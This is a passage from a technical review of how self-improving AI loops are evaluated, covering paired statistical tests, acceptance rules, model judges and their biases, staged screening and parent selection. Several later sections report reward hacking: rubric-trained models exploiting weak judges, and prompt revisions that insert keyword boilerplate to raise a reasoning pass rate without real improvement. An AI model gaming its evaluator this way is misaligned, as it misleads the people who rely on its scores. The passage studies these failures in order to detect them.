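Testing two versions on the same items requires no extra runs and removes much of the noise from the comparison, because an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only the items they disagree on affect the measured difference. Suppose both versions attempt 100 items and disagree on 20, of which the new version gets 13 right and the old one 7. The measured gain is 6 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If each had attempted a different 100 items and scored about 50%, the standard error would have been 7.1 points.

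Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half. The last column is the gap that a 5% significance test requires:

| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Ignoring that the problems are the same | 11 points |
| Matching results problem by problem | 8 points |
| Matching, and averaging many runs | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps so much here because matching has already removed most of the differences between problems, and most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the outputs. Wang found this pattern on many benchmarks, though all of them score answers as right or wrong.

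The same idea works for other kinds of score. A simulator can give the old and new programs the same random events by using the same seeds. For runtimes, the evaluator can alternate between the two programs on one machine, so that a busy period slows both.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If keep-if-better accepts too many lucky candidates, a stricter rule looks like the natural fix. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a sequential test, which examines the evidence item by item and stops as soon as it is strong enough. It works like a series of bets:

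1. Start with a stake of 1 and run both versions on an item.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the item.
3. If only the new version is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the old one is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the new version if the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the new version is no better, each bet is fair at best, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it. The test can therefore stop early, whereas an ordinary significance test would lose its guarantee if someone kept checking it until it passed.

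However, small gains rarely pass. Since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26, a candidate needs at least eight wins, and each loss takes nearly two more wins to offset. If two versions disagree on 8 of 40 items, the new one has to win all eight, which is a gain of 20 percentage points.

ZayxShawn tested PACE with 40 items on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful line, and deleting it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them failed to help on separate questions. PACE accepted only the deletion and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When no real gain was available, keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run and the smallest model lost 4.9 points, while PACE accepted almost nothing. In both experiments, an ordinary paired test with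 a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE. When the harmful line was milder, so that deleting it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18.

PACE's limit of 1 in 20 applies to one candidate at a time, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates may accept about five. Most loops test only the best of several candidates and reuse their items from turn to turn, and Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds in either case.

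Their own comparison covers whole runs and is less encouraging for strict rules. Alongside keep-if-better, they tried:

- McNemar's test, which accepts a candidate only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain
- select-then-confirm, which picks a winner on half the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half
- a calibrated rule, which uses a separate pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help and sets its threshold accordingly.

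None of these alternatives beat keep-if-better. With 16 items, the calibrated rule finished an average of 2.1 points behind over 32 pairs of runs, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. Neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test rejected so much that it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain for the two models on question types. The comparison could have reliably detected a 3.2-point advantage for the calibrated rule, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

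The strict rules did help when Hu and Tang examined decisions one at a time, with fresh items for each. This is also where they tested PACE in its published form. The average effect of one decision on held-out accuracy, in points, was:

| Rule | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | −0.47 | 0.50 |
| PACE | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Calibrated rule | 0.28 | 0.66 |

When a run reuses the same items throughout, the inflated score of the current best version may already act as a threshold, so a second threshold would add little protection and block some real gains. Keep-if-better is therefore a sensible default during the search. A strict test makes more sense for deciding whether to put a new version into use, because a wrong change then does more harm than wasting a few turns.

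### Measuring the first and last versions

A loop's log is a poor record of its progress, whatever rule the loop uses. The fix that needs the fewest extra evaluations is to score the starting and final versions on held-out items. A loop with four candidates, 16 items and 20 turns uses 1,280 evaluations, and checking both versions on 64 new items adds only 128.

Hu and Tang tried this on 151 runs with 16 selection items. The logged gains were too high by 10.8 points on average, and their typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. The check removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. That is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so a 64-item check can correct a large overestimate but can't confirm a small improvement.

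Multiplying each accepted candidate's lead over its group by an estimate of h² can also correct the log, without new evaluations. The correction removed nearly all the average bias, but for individual tasks and models the corrected gains were still off by up to 8.5 points. It can't remove luck that the whole group shares.

The check loses its value if someone uses it to choose between several finalists, because the winner's curse then applies to the new items as well. To avoid this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, fix a shortlist and split a separate pool of items many times. They use one part of each split to set the finalists' weights and the other to measure the weighted result. But at their default setting, finalists with scores of 60% and 50% get weights of 52% and 48%, so the result is close to a simple average over the shortlist. Someone who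 will use only the best finalist should choose it on one set of items and measure it on another.

### Choosing the number of items

The right number of items depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. For a single comparison on the same items, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the standard formula is roughly

n = 8 × q / d²

Here d is the smallest gain worth detecting, as a fraction, and q is the share of items on which the two versions disagree. The 8 is (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection.

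| Smallest gain worth detecting | Disagree on 10% | Disagree on 20% | Disagree on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| 5 points | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Scoring the starting version and a typical rewrite on about 50 items and counting the disagreements gives an estimate of q. If no such trial has been run, Wang's rule of thumb estimates q as p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For an agent that solves half its tasks, this gives q = 0.25, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes 800 items. For costs or runtimes, the variance of the difference on each instance replaces q. In the earlier routing example, that difference had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so detecting an average saving of 1 point takes 8 × 25 / 1² = 200 instances.

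This number applies to the held-out comparison of the first and last versions, where a mistake becomes a false claim. The selection set can be smaller, as long as nobody reports its scores as results. If the budget fixes n instead, the smallest gain that the comparison can reliably detect is d = √(8q/n). With 160 items and 20% disagreement, that is 10 points, so anyone hoping for a 3-point improvement needs more items before starting the run.

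## Working with subjective judgements

Averaging reduces random errors in a score but not a shared bias, and scores based on people's opinions usually contain both. If all the reviewers favour long papers, those papers will get higher average scores, and a loop that selects on the average will produce longer papers.

### Disagreement and bias

Experts can disagree often without any shared bias. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a study of machine-generated research directions, experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts per pair. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If one report in each pair is better and each expert independently picks it with probability p, then

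chance that two experts agree = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.58 when p = 0.7. A majority of five such experts would pick the better report 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single expert.

A language model that judged the same reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other, though ten pairs is a small test. *InsightPro* (2026) reports a similar result for 72 research ideas. The average correlation between experts' scores was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43.

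A judge can agree well with experts on average and still have a bias that matters to a self-improvement loop. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews, and experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen judge gave those drafts a chess-style rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the usual chess scale, that gap means the judge almost never preferred a human draft. Yet the same judge agreed moderately well with experts (a correlation of 0.55) about which drafts covered the important papers.

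*PromptOps* (2026) lists three common biases. Model judges may favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt, because of its length or fluency, or because it comes from their own model family. Using a more capable judge doesn't automatically remove these biases.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an LLM judge that gave 4 out of 5 to a code library with passwords in its source and error handling that silently discarded every error. The judge praised the faulty error handling as defensive.

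Bias also matters more as a run goes on. Suppose the candidates' real quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a judge's bias towards length, which is unrelated to quality, adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. After averaging removes the noise, length accounts for 20% of the variance in scores. Once all the candidates are competent and the standard deviation of their quality has fallen to 1 point, length accounts for half.

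In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of AI health coaches, a trained human rater agreed with the model judge on 62 of 80 pairs of replies, but agreement fell as the coach improved. Early pairs often included a reply with a clear mistake, while later pairs differed only in subtleties such as timing and phrasing. A judge that passes a test on early candidates therefore needs another test on late ones.

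### Substitutes for an exact check

| Source of the score | What it measures | What sustained selection may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Past human decisions | Agreement with what people decided at the time | Those people's habits, and how often they said yes |
| Expert marks | A few experts' opinion of each candidate | Those experts' tastes |
| Written rubric | How many listed requirements a candidate meets | Long answers that mention every item |
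| Pairwise comparison | Which of two candidates looks better | Confident style and bold claims |
| Language model as judge | The model's estimate of quality | Any bias the model has |

Rubrics, expert marking and model marking are often used together. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that either an expert or a model can apply. Expert marks are usually the best evidence, but they are too slow and expensive to collect for thousands of candidates, so most loops use a model to mark candidates and experts to check its marks.

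A model judge does better with information that the candidate's author lacked. Kim suggests giving it an expert's proof to compare with the candidate's. A judge that lacks information it needs can do harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system repeatedly revised its answers in response to such a judge's reports, while a separate program scored the results. The system's final scores were lower than its starting scores on all three benchmarks, by 0.092, 0.073 and 0.037, though the interval for the smallest loss reached zero. For factual questions, the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source material, which is common in practice.

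### Predicting conference decisions

The paper-review experiment in *Hyperagents* used past human decisions. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent the full text of an AI paper and asked for a verdict, accept or reject. The correct answer was the decision that a leading conference had actually made. Agents could learn from the results on 100 papers, a second 100 formed the selection set, and a third 100 formed the held-out set. These are the median results on the held-out papers:

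| Reviewer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.510 |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.570–0.650 |
| Existing reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2 | 0.630 | |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.590–0.750 |
| DGM-H, starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 | 0.0–0.560 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 greatly overstates what the agents learned about papers. The starting agent scored zero because of the formatting failure described earlier, and a program that accepted every paper in the right format would have scored about 0.5. It is fairer to compare 0.710 with that 0.5 and with the existing reviewer's 0.630. DGM-H leads the existing reviewer by eight papers in 100, and its interval includes 0.630. DGM-H's lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant.

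The agents found a useful way to organise the task of reviewing papers. One early version told the model to be "rigorous and critical", which gave unreliable results. A later version made the model work through a checklist of weaknesses before deciding. The best agent's prompt listed criteria for acceptance, all of which a paper had to meet, and grounds for rejection, any one of which could be enough. It also told the model to reject papers in doubtful cases, so some of the gain may have come from making a lenient model reject papers more often.

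An agent can match past decisions without reviewing well. The evaluator scored only the agent's verdict, so a correct verdict with a mistaken explanation got full credit. The decisions were also public, and the model may have seen some of them in training. If the conferences undervalued some kinds of work, an agent that copied the error would score higher than one that corrected it. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as agreement with historical decisions, and suggest measuring review quality directly.

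### The version that accepted 94% of papers

The logs from one run show how a change of wording can ruin a judge. The meta agent kept these figures on three versions of the reviewer:

| Version | Papers accepted | Real acceptances found | Real rejections found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25% | 38% | 88% | 63% |
| 64 | 53% | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| 66 | 94% | 96% | 8% | 52% |

Version 55 was too harsh, and version 64 was more balanced. The meta agent then tried to combine their strengths but overcorrected. According to its notes, phrases such as "critical yet fair" and "recognize strong work" made the model accept almost everything.

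These figures are consistent only if the conferences had accepted about half of the papers. Version 66 correctly judged 96% of the accepted papers and 8% of the rejected ones, for an overall accuracy of 52%, barely better than chance. A drop in accuracy from 61% to 52% on 100 papers could be bad luck, but a 94% acceptance rate could not. Any loop that chooses among a few verdicts should therefore record how often it gives each one.

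Versions 55 and 64 had almost the same accuracy, but version 55 would reject most good papers and version 64 would accept many weak ones. Whoever sets up the loop has to decide which mistake is worse and give it more weight in the score.

The meta agent's next plan included clearer grounds for rejection and a target of rejecting 55–65% of papers. A target can correct an extreme bias, but it doesn't help the model decide which papers to reject, and an agent that rejected 60% of them at random would still be right only half the time.

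### Improving an existing proof grader

Starting from a working grader avoids the problem of a meaningless zero. ProofAutoGrader is a carefully written prompt for marking solutions to Olympiad problems, published with the benchmark used in the earlier transfer experiment. Zhang and colleagues made it the starting task agent, added a meta agent from an earlier run, and ran DGM-H for 200 turns. They then tested the old and new graders on 100 held-out solutions and on the full benchmark:

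| Measure | ProofAutoGrader | Evolved grader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 100 held-out solutions | 0.670 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy, full benchmark | 0.561 | 0.601 |
| Mean error, full benchmark | 0.178 | 0.175 |

The gain on the held-out solutions is only three marks, too few to mean much. On the full benchmark of about 1,000 solutions, the gain is 4 points. If exactly one of the graders was right on 20% of these solutions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to come from chance in which solutions were chosen.

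However, the full benchmark apparently includes the 200 solutions that the run used for feedback and selection. Overfitting to those solutions could explain part of the gain. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, since it would need to have added 20 points on them. The evolved prompt also states how often to expect each mark, and those frequencies may not suit other collections of proofs.

The mean error barely changed. It appears to be a fraction of full marks, which would mean it fell from about 1.25 to 1.23 marks out of 7. If each extra correct grade had removed an error of just one mark, and nothing else had changed, the mean error would have fallen by about 0.04 marks. It fell by about half that, so the new grader must make some large errors that the old one did not.

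The evolved grader improved most on nearly correct solutions. It gave full marks to 70 of these, compared with 98 for ProofAutoGrader. Fewer false acceptances would be valuable in a loop that selects proofs. However, the share of fully correct solutions that the grader recognised also fell, from 92% to 86%.

The experiment therefore shows only that, in one run, a loop made a good grader slightly better at reproducing experts' marks on one benchmark. The evolved grader still gives the wrong mark to 40% of solutions, so it would make a poor final check.

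### Optimising against a judge

The best test of a judge is to optimise its score and see whether independent ratings rise too. Most experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning instead of an evolutionary loop, but both methods favour outputs that the judge scores highly.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), one of the more successful cases, trained a Qwen model to write research plans. Another model extracted goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original Qwen model used the rubrics to score the plans. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, also scored plans on a separate set, but its scores did not count towards the training reward.

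The training judge's score and Claude's score rose together until about step 120. After that, the training judge's score kept rising and Claude's lagged behind. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker judge to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100 and had 25 experts compare its plans with the original model's. The experts spent 225 hours on 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal.

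| Question to the experts | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Optimising a judge's score produced plans that experts preferred overall but considered less feasible. The training judge had scored the plans as better on cost and effort, while Claude had scored them as worse. The experts' view of feasibility suggests that Claude's score was the more accurate one. It would still have been weak evidence about any individual plan, because a panel of three strong models agreed with the experts only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

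A weak judge can go wrong sooner. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the rubric items for which the judge had just begun to give credit. They then measured the share that three leading models, from different companies, all rejected:

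| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Its typical errors were giving credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or were merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of errors, but about a seventh as many.

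Training with a stronger judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the answer from the model trained with the stronger judge for 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

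This is probably because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. No people rated these answers, so the result depends on the three models, whose agreement with human graders was in the range earlier studies found between humans.

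The effect also occurs when a loop rewrites only prompts. Wahi's system revised the instructions for agents that reviewed contracts, and kept a revision if the agents' scores didn't fall. Part of the score was whether a judge thought the agent's reasoning matched a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the revised instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage containing them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faults. This is a field report from small test sets, though the unchanged precision makes the exploit clear.

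Without an outside rating, such an exploit can be mistaken for progress. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an evolutionary loop whose plans received rising average scores from model reviewers until the fourth generation, when the scores levelled off. Two different review forms showed the same pattern, so it was not a quirk of one form, but the models that filled them in could still have been biased.

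### The case for rubrics

A rubric scores every candidate on the same scale, so a new candidate can be compared with one archived 50 turns earlier. It also records which requirements a candidate failed, so the next edit can address them. Experts can check the criteria before the run. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

The evidence on over-optimisation suggests that the rubric should subtract marks for false claims and irrelevant material, that each item should contain only one requirement, and that ordinary code should enforce length limits. Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words and made the judge list a plan's weaknesses before marking it, which brought the marks closer to those of stronger models.

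*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some rubric items at each step, so that training never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. The second approach is easier to use in an evolutionary loop, because changing the items between turns would make scores in the archive harder to compare.

### The case for tournaments

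People often find it easier to choose between two essays than to decide whether one deserves 6 or 7 out of 10. In a tournament, the judge makes many such choices and a statistical model turns them into ratings, as AlphaProof Nexus does with rankings of proof sketches. Judging every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, but a four-round Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records in each round, takes only 32.

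*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tested both approaches on written mathematical proofs. For each problem, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and selected one, and humans judged whether it was correct. Ranking the proofs worked better than marking each one separately, and selection by a Swiss tournament improved accuracy by 17% over 134 problems.

The advantage of pairwise comparison may shrink when the marks are less noisy. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compared a pairwise tournament with the average of 32 judgements per proof and found no clear winner. Using more than 32 judgements brought no improvement. For eight proofs, averaging takes 256 judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56, although each comparison requires reading two proofs.

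Creative writing may have no agreed scale, so comparison is the natural choice, but the judge still has to share the readers' taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of error-free texts matched for length. Standard reward models, which output only a score, did little better than chance at predicting which text people preferred. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of short stories, found that small models trained on readers' choices beat the best general-purpose judge. A further test with people confirmed that a judge that scored well on the benchmark could pick better stories.

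In a tournament, a bold claim may win a side-by-side comparison even if nobody has checked it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports a judge that treated a research plan's citations as evidence against its novelty and preferred a rival plan with bolder, unchecked claims. A tournament also only compares candidates with each other, so the winner of a weak field may still be weak. And if each new candidate has to beat only the current best, the loop can drift towards whatever style the judge favours.

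To limit the drift, the evaluator can compare every candidate with the same few examples, including the starting version and a good human-made one. It should also run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. A sensible approach is to use a rubric for the essential requirements and a tournament to choose among the candidates that meet them.

### A procedure for using a model judge

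The judge should be calibrated on a sample that at least two experts have labelled independently, because the experts' agreement with each other is the standard for the judge. With 100 labels and 80% agreement, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The sample should include early and late candidates, human and AI work, and pairs that differ only in length.

A judge can overfit too, so it helps to keep some labels aside for testing. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 repositories until it matched 80% of the human scores. Across all 54 repositories it matched 51.9%, which works out at 41% for the other 39. Part of that drop may be due to the labels, since a model produced the ones for those 39.

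Small changes to the judge may help. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that adding 20 labelled examples to a judge's prompt raised its agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten other examples. The judge still scored completeness too low, but by 0.08 instead of 0.12. Wahi's best change was to make the judge write its reasons before its score. This raised exact matches from 23 to 28 repositories, but the original prompt had produced 25, so the evidence is weak.

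**2. A second judge should stay outside the loop.** It should come from a different model family and rate overall quality without the loop's rubric, because a judge that uses the same rubric will miss the rubric's faults. *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger second judge score the same answers every 20 training steps. It tracks the gap between the two scores and the share of rubric items that only the first judge accepts. Neither the second judge's scores nor its comments should reach the program that proposes changes.

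**3. People should read the top candidates by hand.** They should see them mixed with random candidates and the starting version, without scores. If a fifth of the top candidates are exploits that a careful reader would recognise, reading ten of them gives an 89% chance of finding at least one. Fixed checks should then reject any exploit the readers find, regardless of the judge's verdict.

**4. Stopping when the two scores diverge.** The second score is noisy, so a single dip is not enough reason to stop. If the first score rises over two or three checks in a row while the second stays level or falls, the run should stop and return to the last version before the scores diverged. Experts should then compare that version with the starting one on new items, as Goel and colleagues did. If they see no improvement, the judge needs fixing before another run.

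## Working with slow or expensive feedback

A model judge returns a score in seconds, but a laboratory test can take ten days. A loop that waits for each laboratory result before proposing more candidates can build on earlier results only about three times a month. Such a loop needs either more carefully chosen tests or a faster test that ranks candidates similarly.

### How evaluation time limits the number of generations

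Each generation builds on the scores of earlier ones, so generations have to run one after another. If everything except evaluation took no time at all, 30 days would allow:

| What the evaluator runs | Time per generation | Generations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A search heuristic with a 100-second limit | 100 seconds | 25,920 |
| A logic solver on hard problems | 5,000 seconds | 518 |
| Training runs for a large ranking model | 5.7 hours | 126 |
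| A laboratory binding test | 10 days | 3 |

Extra machines add candidates to each generation, but they can't add generations once all the tests run at the same time. The solver row comes from *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), which evolved programs for SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Its evaluator spread the tests of two solvers on 400 formulas over 800 machines. A round still took 5,000 seconds, the time limit for a single formula, which allows 17 rounds a day. Evaluation took about 90,000 processor-hours in total. When tests are quicker, a loop can waste far more of them. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) designed prefetchers, the parts of a processor that predict which data it will need next. It reports that one run produced more than 12,000 candidates, about half of which contributed nothing.

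Waiting for the slowest test in each batch adds further delay. AlphaEvolve avoids this with what *ThetaEvolve* describes as an asynchronous pipeline, which runs evaluations in parallel and doesn't stop for each one. But the loop then generates new candidates before it has the results of earlier ones. With 20 tests always in progress, it generates each candidate without the results of about 19 others. This is probably partly why AlphaEvolve needed more model calls with 20 threads than with two.

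### Staged evaluation

The simplest saving is to stop testing bad candidates early. Suppose a run produces 80 candidates and the selection set has 60 tasks. Scoring every candidate on every task takes 80 × 60 = 4,800 task runs. If a 10-task screen comes first and 40% of the candidates pass it, the total is

80 × 10 + 32 × 50 = 2,400

which is half as many. The screening tasks count towards the full score, so staging never takes more runs than full evaluation, even if every candidate passes.

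The saving depends on the share of candidates that pass screening, which is easy to confuse with the pass mark. In the Polyglot runs of Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to solve more than 40% of its ten screening tasks to be tested on the other 50. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) reran the hyperagent system with almost the same pass mark, at least four tasks out of ten. In the median run, only 5% of candidates reached full evaluation. At that rate, 80 candidates would take 1,000 task runs.

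Screening child agents on about ten tasks takes few resources, but this screen filtered them poorly. The starting agent solved about 16% of a separate set of tasks. An agent at that level would pass a typical ten-task screen by luck about 6% of the time, so the children that passed may have been little better than the rest.

Setting the pass mark relative to the current agents avoids this problem. *Raven* (2026) screens each candidate by comparing it with its parent on the same random sample of tasks, and draws a new sample every round. The parent already has results for the whole set, so it doesn't need to be run again. As with EPOCH's unresolved verdict, a crashed test shouldn't count against the candidate, so *HarnessBank* (2026) repairs the test and repeats it during screening.

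### What a screen throws away

DGM-H scores tasks that an agent never attempted as zero. Suppose one agent solves 5 of the 10 screening tasks and then 13 of the other 50, for a score of 18/60 = 0.30. Another solves 4 of the 10, just misses the pass mark and stops there. Its recorded score is 4/60 = 0.07, even if it would also have reached 0.30 on the full set. With a midpoint of 0.30, DGM-H's rule for choosing parents gives the two agents weights of 0.50 and 0.09 before it counts their children, so one task has cut the second agent's weight by more than four fifths. Such bad luck isn't rare, since an agent that can solve half of all tasks has a 38% chance of solving four or fewer out of ten.

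A screen also disadvantages candidates whose changes help only after further edits. A promising redesign with one small bug may score zero. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that encountered this problem and could change its own selection rules. On one task, the agent concluded that the zero-scoring candidates "held the real designs", so it gave them a small chance of being parents. On another, it devoted about 18% of its selections to repair work descended from failed candidates.

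Another remedy is to retest existing agents. *RoboPhD* (2026) evolves agents that turn questions into database queries. In the later part of a run, it sometimes tests four existing agents instead of creating a new one, favouring those with above-average ratings and few tests.

The only way to know how many good candidates a screen rejects is to fully evaluate some of the rejected ones. *EverMine* (2026), a study of agents that search for investment signals, did this for 11 rejected candidates. Four would have improved the portfolio, six would have made it worse and one would have made no difference. But three of the four no longer helped when the candidates were added one at a time, presumably because earlier additions had already provided the same gain. In the example with 80 candidates, fully testing 5 of the 48 rejected ones would take 250 extra task runs, about a tenth of the budget.

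### An agent's worth as a parent

Some feedback is still delayed even when tests are fast. An agent's value as a parent depends on how good its descendants turn out to be, but the loop has to choose parents before those descendants exist. DGM assumes that high-scoring agents make good parents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption on completed runs and found that an agent's benchmark score was a weak guide to later improvement. For each agent with descendants, they compared the score used to choose parents with the best score any descendant later reached. For DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), it was 0.44 and 0.27 respectively.

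Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

clade score = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

| | Own results | Children's results | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 and 1 of 10 | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 17/30 = 0.57 |

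A is the better parent if A and B are judged only by their own results, but HGM ranks B higher because B's children have done well. The clade score also uses 30 results instead of 10, so luck affects it less.

HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. DGM tests a new child on a whole batch of tasks straight away and keeps going even if the child fails the first nine. HGM takes one small step at a time:

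1. It raises the number of tests so far to the power 0.6. If the result is at least the number of agents in the archive, it creates a new agent. Otherwise, it tests an existing one.
2. To create an agent, it picks a parent by clade score.
3. To run a test, it picks an agent by that agent's own results and gives it one more task.

The rule in step 1 allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Both choices use Thompson sampling. The loop draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on its successes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest number. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it still gets picked sometimes. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, so the remaining tests go mostly to the agents that look best. An agent that starts badly receives fewer tests, and the tasks it never attempted don't count against it.

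HGM selects its final agent using a deliberately cautious estimate of each agent's ability, so an agent that solved 5 out of 5 tasks would rank below one that solved 50 out of 60.

In the main comparison, every system could run up to 800 single-task tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
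| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM used 2.38 times fewer processor-hours than DGM on SWE-bench and 6.86 times fewer on Polyglot. Both ran the same number of tests, so much of the saving probably comes from HGM's asynchronous design, which starts a new step as soon as a processor is free. Giving DGM the same scheduling might close a good part of the gap.

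The lead in accuracy is only about two tasks on each benchmark, too few to show that clade scores find better agents. The evidence for the clade score itself is stronger. Its correlation with later improvement was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, and Wang and colleagues left the most successful branch out of each clade score so that the score couldn't include the result it was predicting. These correlations give more weight to agents that were tested more. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

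Scoring parents by their descendants can also lead to poor results, at least when the loop evolves solutions and the model that writes the edits is frozen. In one of *Organon*'s tasks, the agent ranked each parent by the higher of its own score and its best child's. This kept a parent with a speedup of 1.13 ahead of a candidate with 2.85, and led to the two worst results in that batch. The agent then cut the weight of this factor to 5%.

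### Predicting an edit's effect before testing it

HGM decides where the next test should go. Xie and colleagues instead try to improve each edit before its test, by adding a forecaster to the hyperagent system. The forecaster is an editable program that calls a frozen language model. One turn goes like this:

1. The parent's meta agent drafts a change to the code.
2. The forecaster reads the draft, the parent's results and the archive, then predicts what the child will do on each task.
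3. If the predicted score is too low, the meta agent receives the forecast and may revise the draft once.
4. The evaluator tests the child, whatever the forecast.

The forecast never replaces a test, so the method saves evaluations only if it makes better use of them.

Predictions for each task are more useful than one overall score because different failures need different repairs. On coding tasks, the forecaster gives separate probabilities for a patch that passes the tests, a patch that fails them, an unfinished run and a run that produces no patch. In one case, a draft left some instructions outside a text string, which broke the program, and the forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of an unfinished run. The meta agent repaired the string, and the child then solved 11 tasks.

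The meta agent revises the draft when

predicted score − b < parent's score

where b is the forecaster's average overestimate so far. For example, suppose the parent scored 0.30 and the forecaster predicts 0.34 for the child. If past forecasts have been 0.06 too high on average, the corrected prediction is 0.28, and the draft goes back for revision.

The forecaster changes too, but under a stricter rule than the agents. Every five generations, the meta agent writes a new version. The old version stays in use for the next five generations. The new version then forecasts the same edits from the same information, without access to the results. It replaces the old version only if it predicts individual task results better and its errors in predicting the overall score, apart from any constant bias, are no larger.

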